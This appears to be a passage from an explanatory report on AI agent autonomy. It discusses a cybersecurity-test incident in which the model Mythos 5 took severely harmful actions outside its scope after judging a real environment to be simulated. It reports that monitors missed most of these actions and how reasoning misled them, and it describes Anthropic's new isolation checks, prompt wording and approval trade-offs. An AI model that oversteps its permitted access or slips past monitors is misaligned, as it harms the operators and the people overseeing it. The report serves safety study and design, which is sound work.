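A model that reviews the action may repeat the error. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Auto mode was already designed to ignore the agent's reasoning to avoid this problem, and it would have blocked 66% of the same actions. But it would have blocked only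 7% of the research model's actions, which looked like an ordinary test. The reversibility ratings in the February study have a similar weakness, because Claude judged each action from its context without being able to inspect the affected systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show that the risk is negligible, because the runs were not independent. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so a single faulty configuration could expose many runs at once. A thousand harmless runs are little evidence that the next one is safe if they all had an open connection that the models hadn't used.

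### What Anthropic changed

The company paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it added safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The new practices require Anthropic and its partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for other routes, and should have the model try to escape under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should end the run and alert a person if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

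Anthropic also changed how prompts should describe limits, from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If the old wording is wrong about the environment, an agent that trusts it may conclude that anything it finds online is fake. The new wording is an instruction, so it remains valid whether or not the connection is open. A laboratory could similarly tell an agent not to use anything in a certain freezer, instead of telling it that the freezer is empty.

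Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behave better than the older Mythos 5, though the improvement is hard to measure. In a simulated version of the tests, they took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs respectively, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The tests therefore don't measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

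### The case for more autonomy

Every approval delays the work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others, though some of that difference may be because more productive programmers choose auto mode. A laboratory robot that waits overnight for a signature loses a night's work, and a culture may spoil. Constant approval also makes people less attentive, as the test with the dangerous commands showed. Anthropic therefore advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action. It thinks such laws would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene when it matters.

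The evidence against requiring approval for everything is strong, but it supports asking people less often, not leaving them out. Somebody who gets five requests in a month is less likely to approve them by reflex than somebody who gets 50 in a session. Monitoring is a weak substitute for approval when nobody can recognise the problem in time, as the Data & Society researchers found with coding agents in biology. In the cybersecurity tests, records of the models' actions existed from the start, yet nobody intervened during any of the seven runs. A monitor has even less information to act on when an experiment takes months to produce a result.

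People's preference for fewer interruptions is also a poor guide to how much autonomy is safe. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The training for a second version left this out and penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, and it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

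A laboratory can require approval only for steps that are or may be irreversible. Suppose that asking a person costs $20 in time and delay, that 1% of steps are mistakes, that an irreversible mistake costs $10,000, and that the person catches every mistake. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the step is irreversible is above 20%. If the person catches only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 40%, and at the 5% caught by the tired testers, asking is never worthwhile. Approvals are therefore more useful when requests are rare enough for people to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when auto mode is on.
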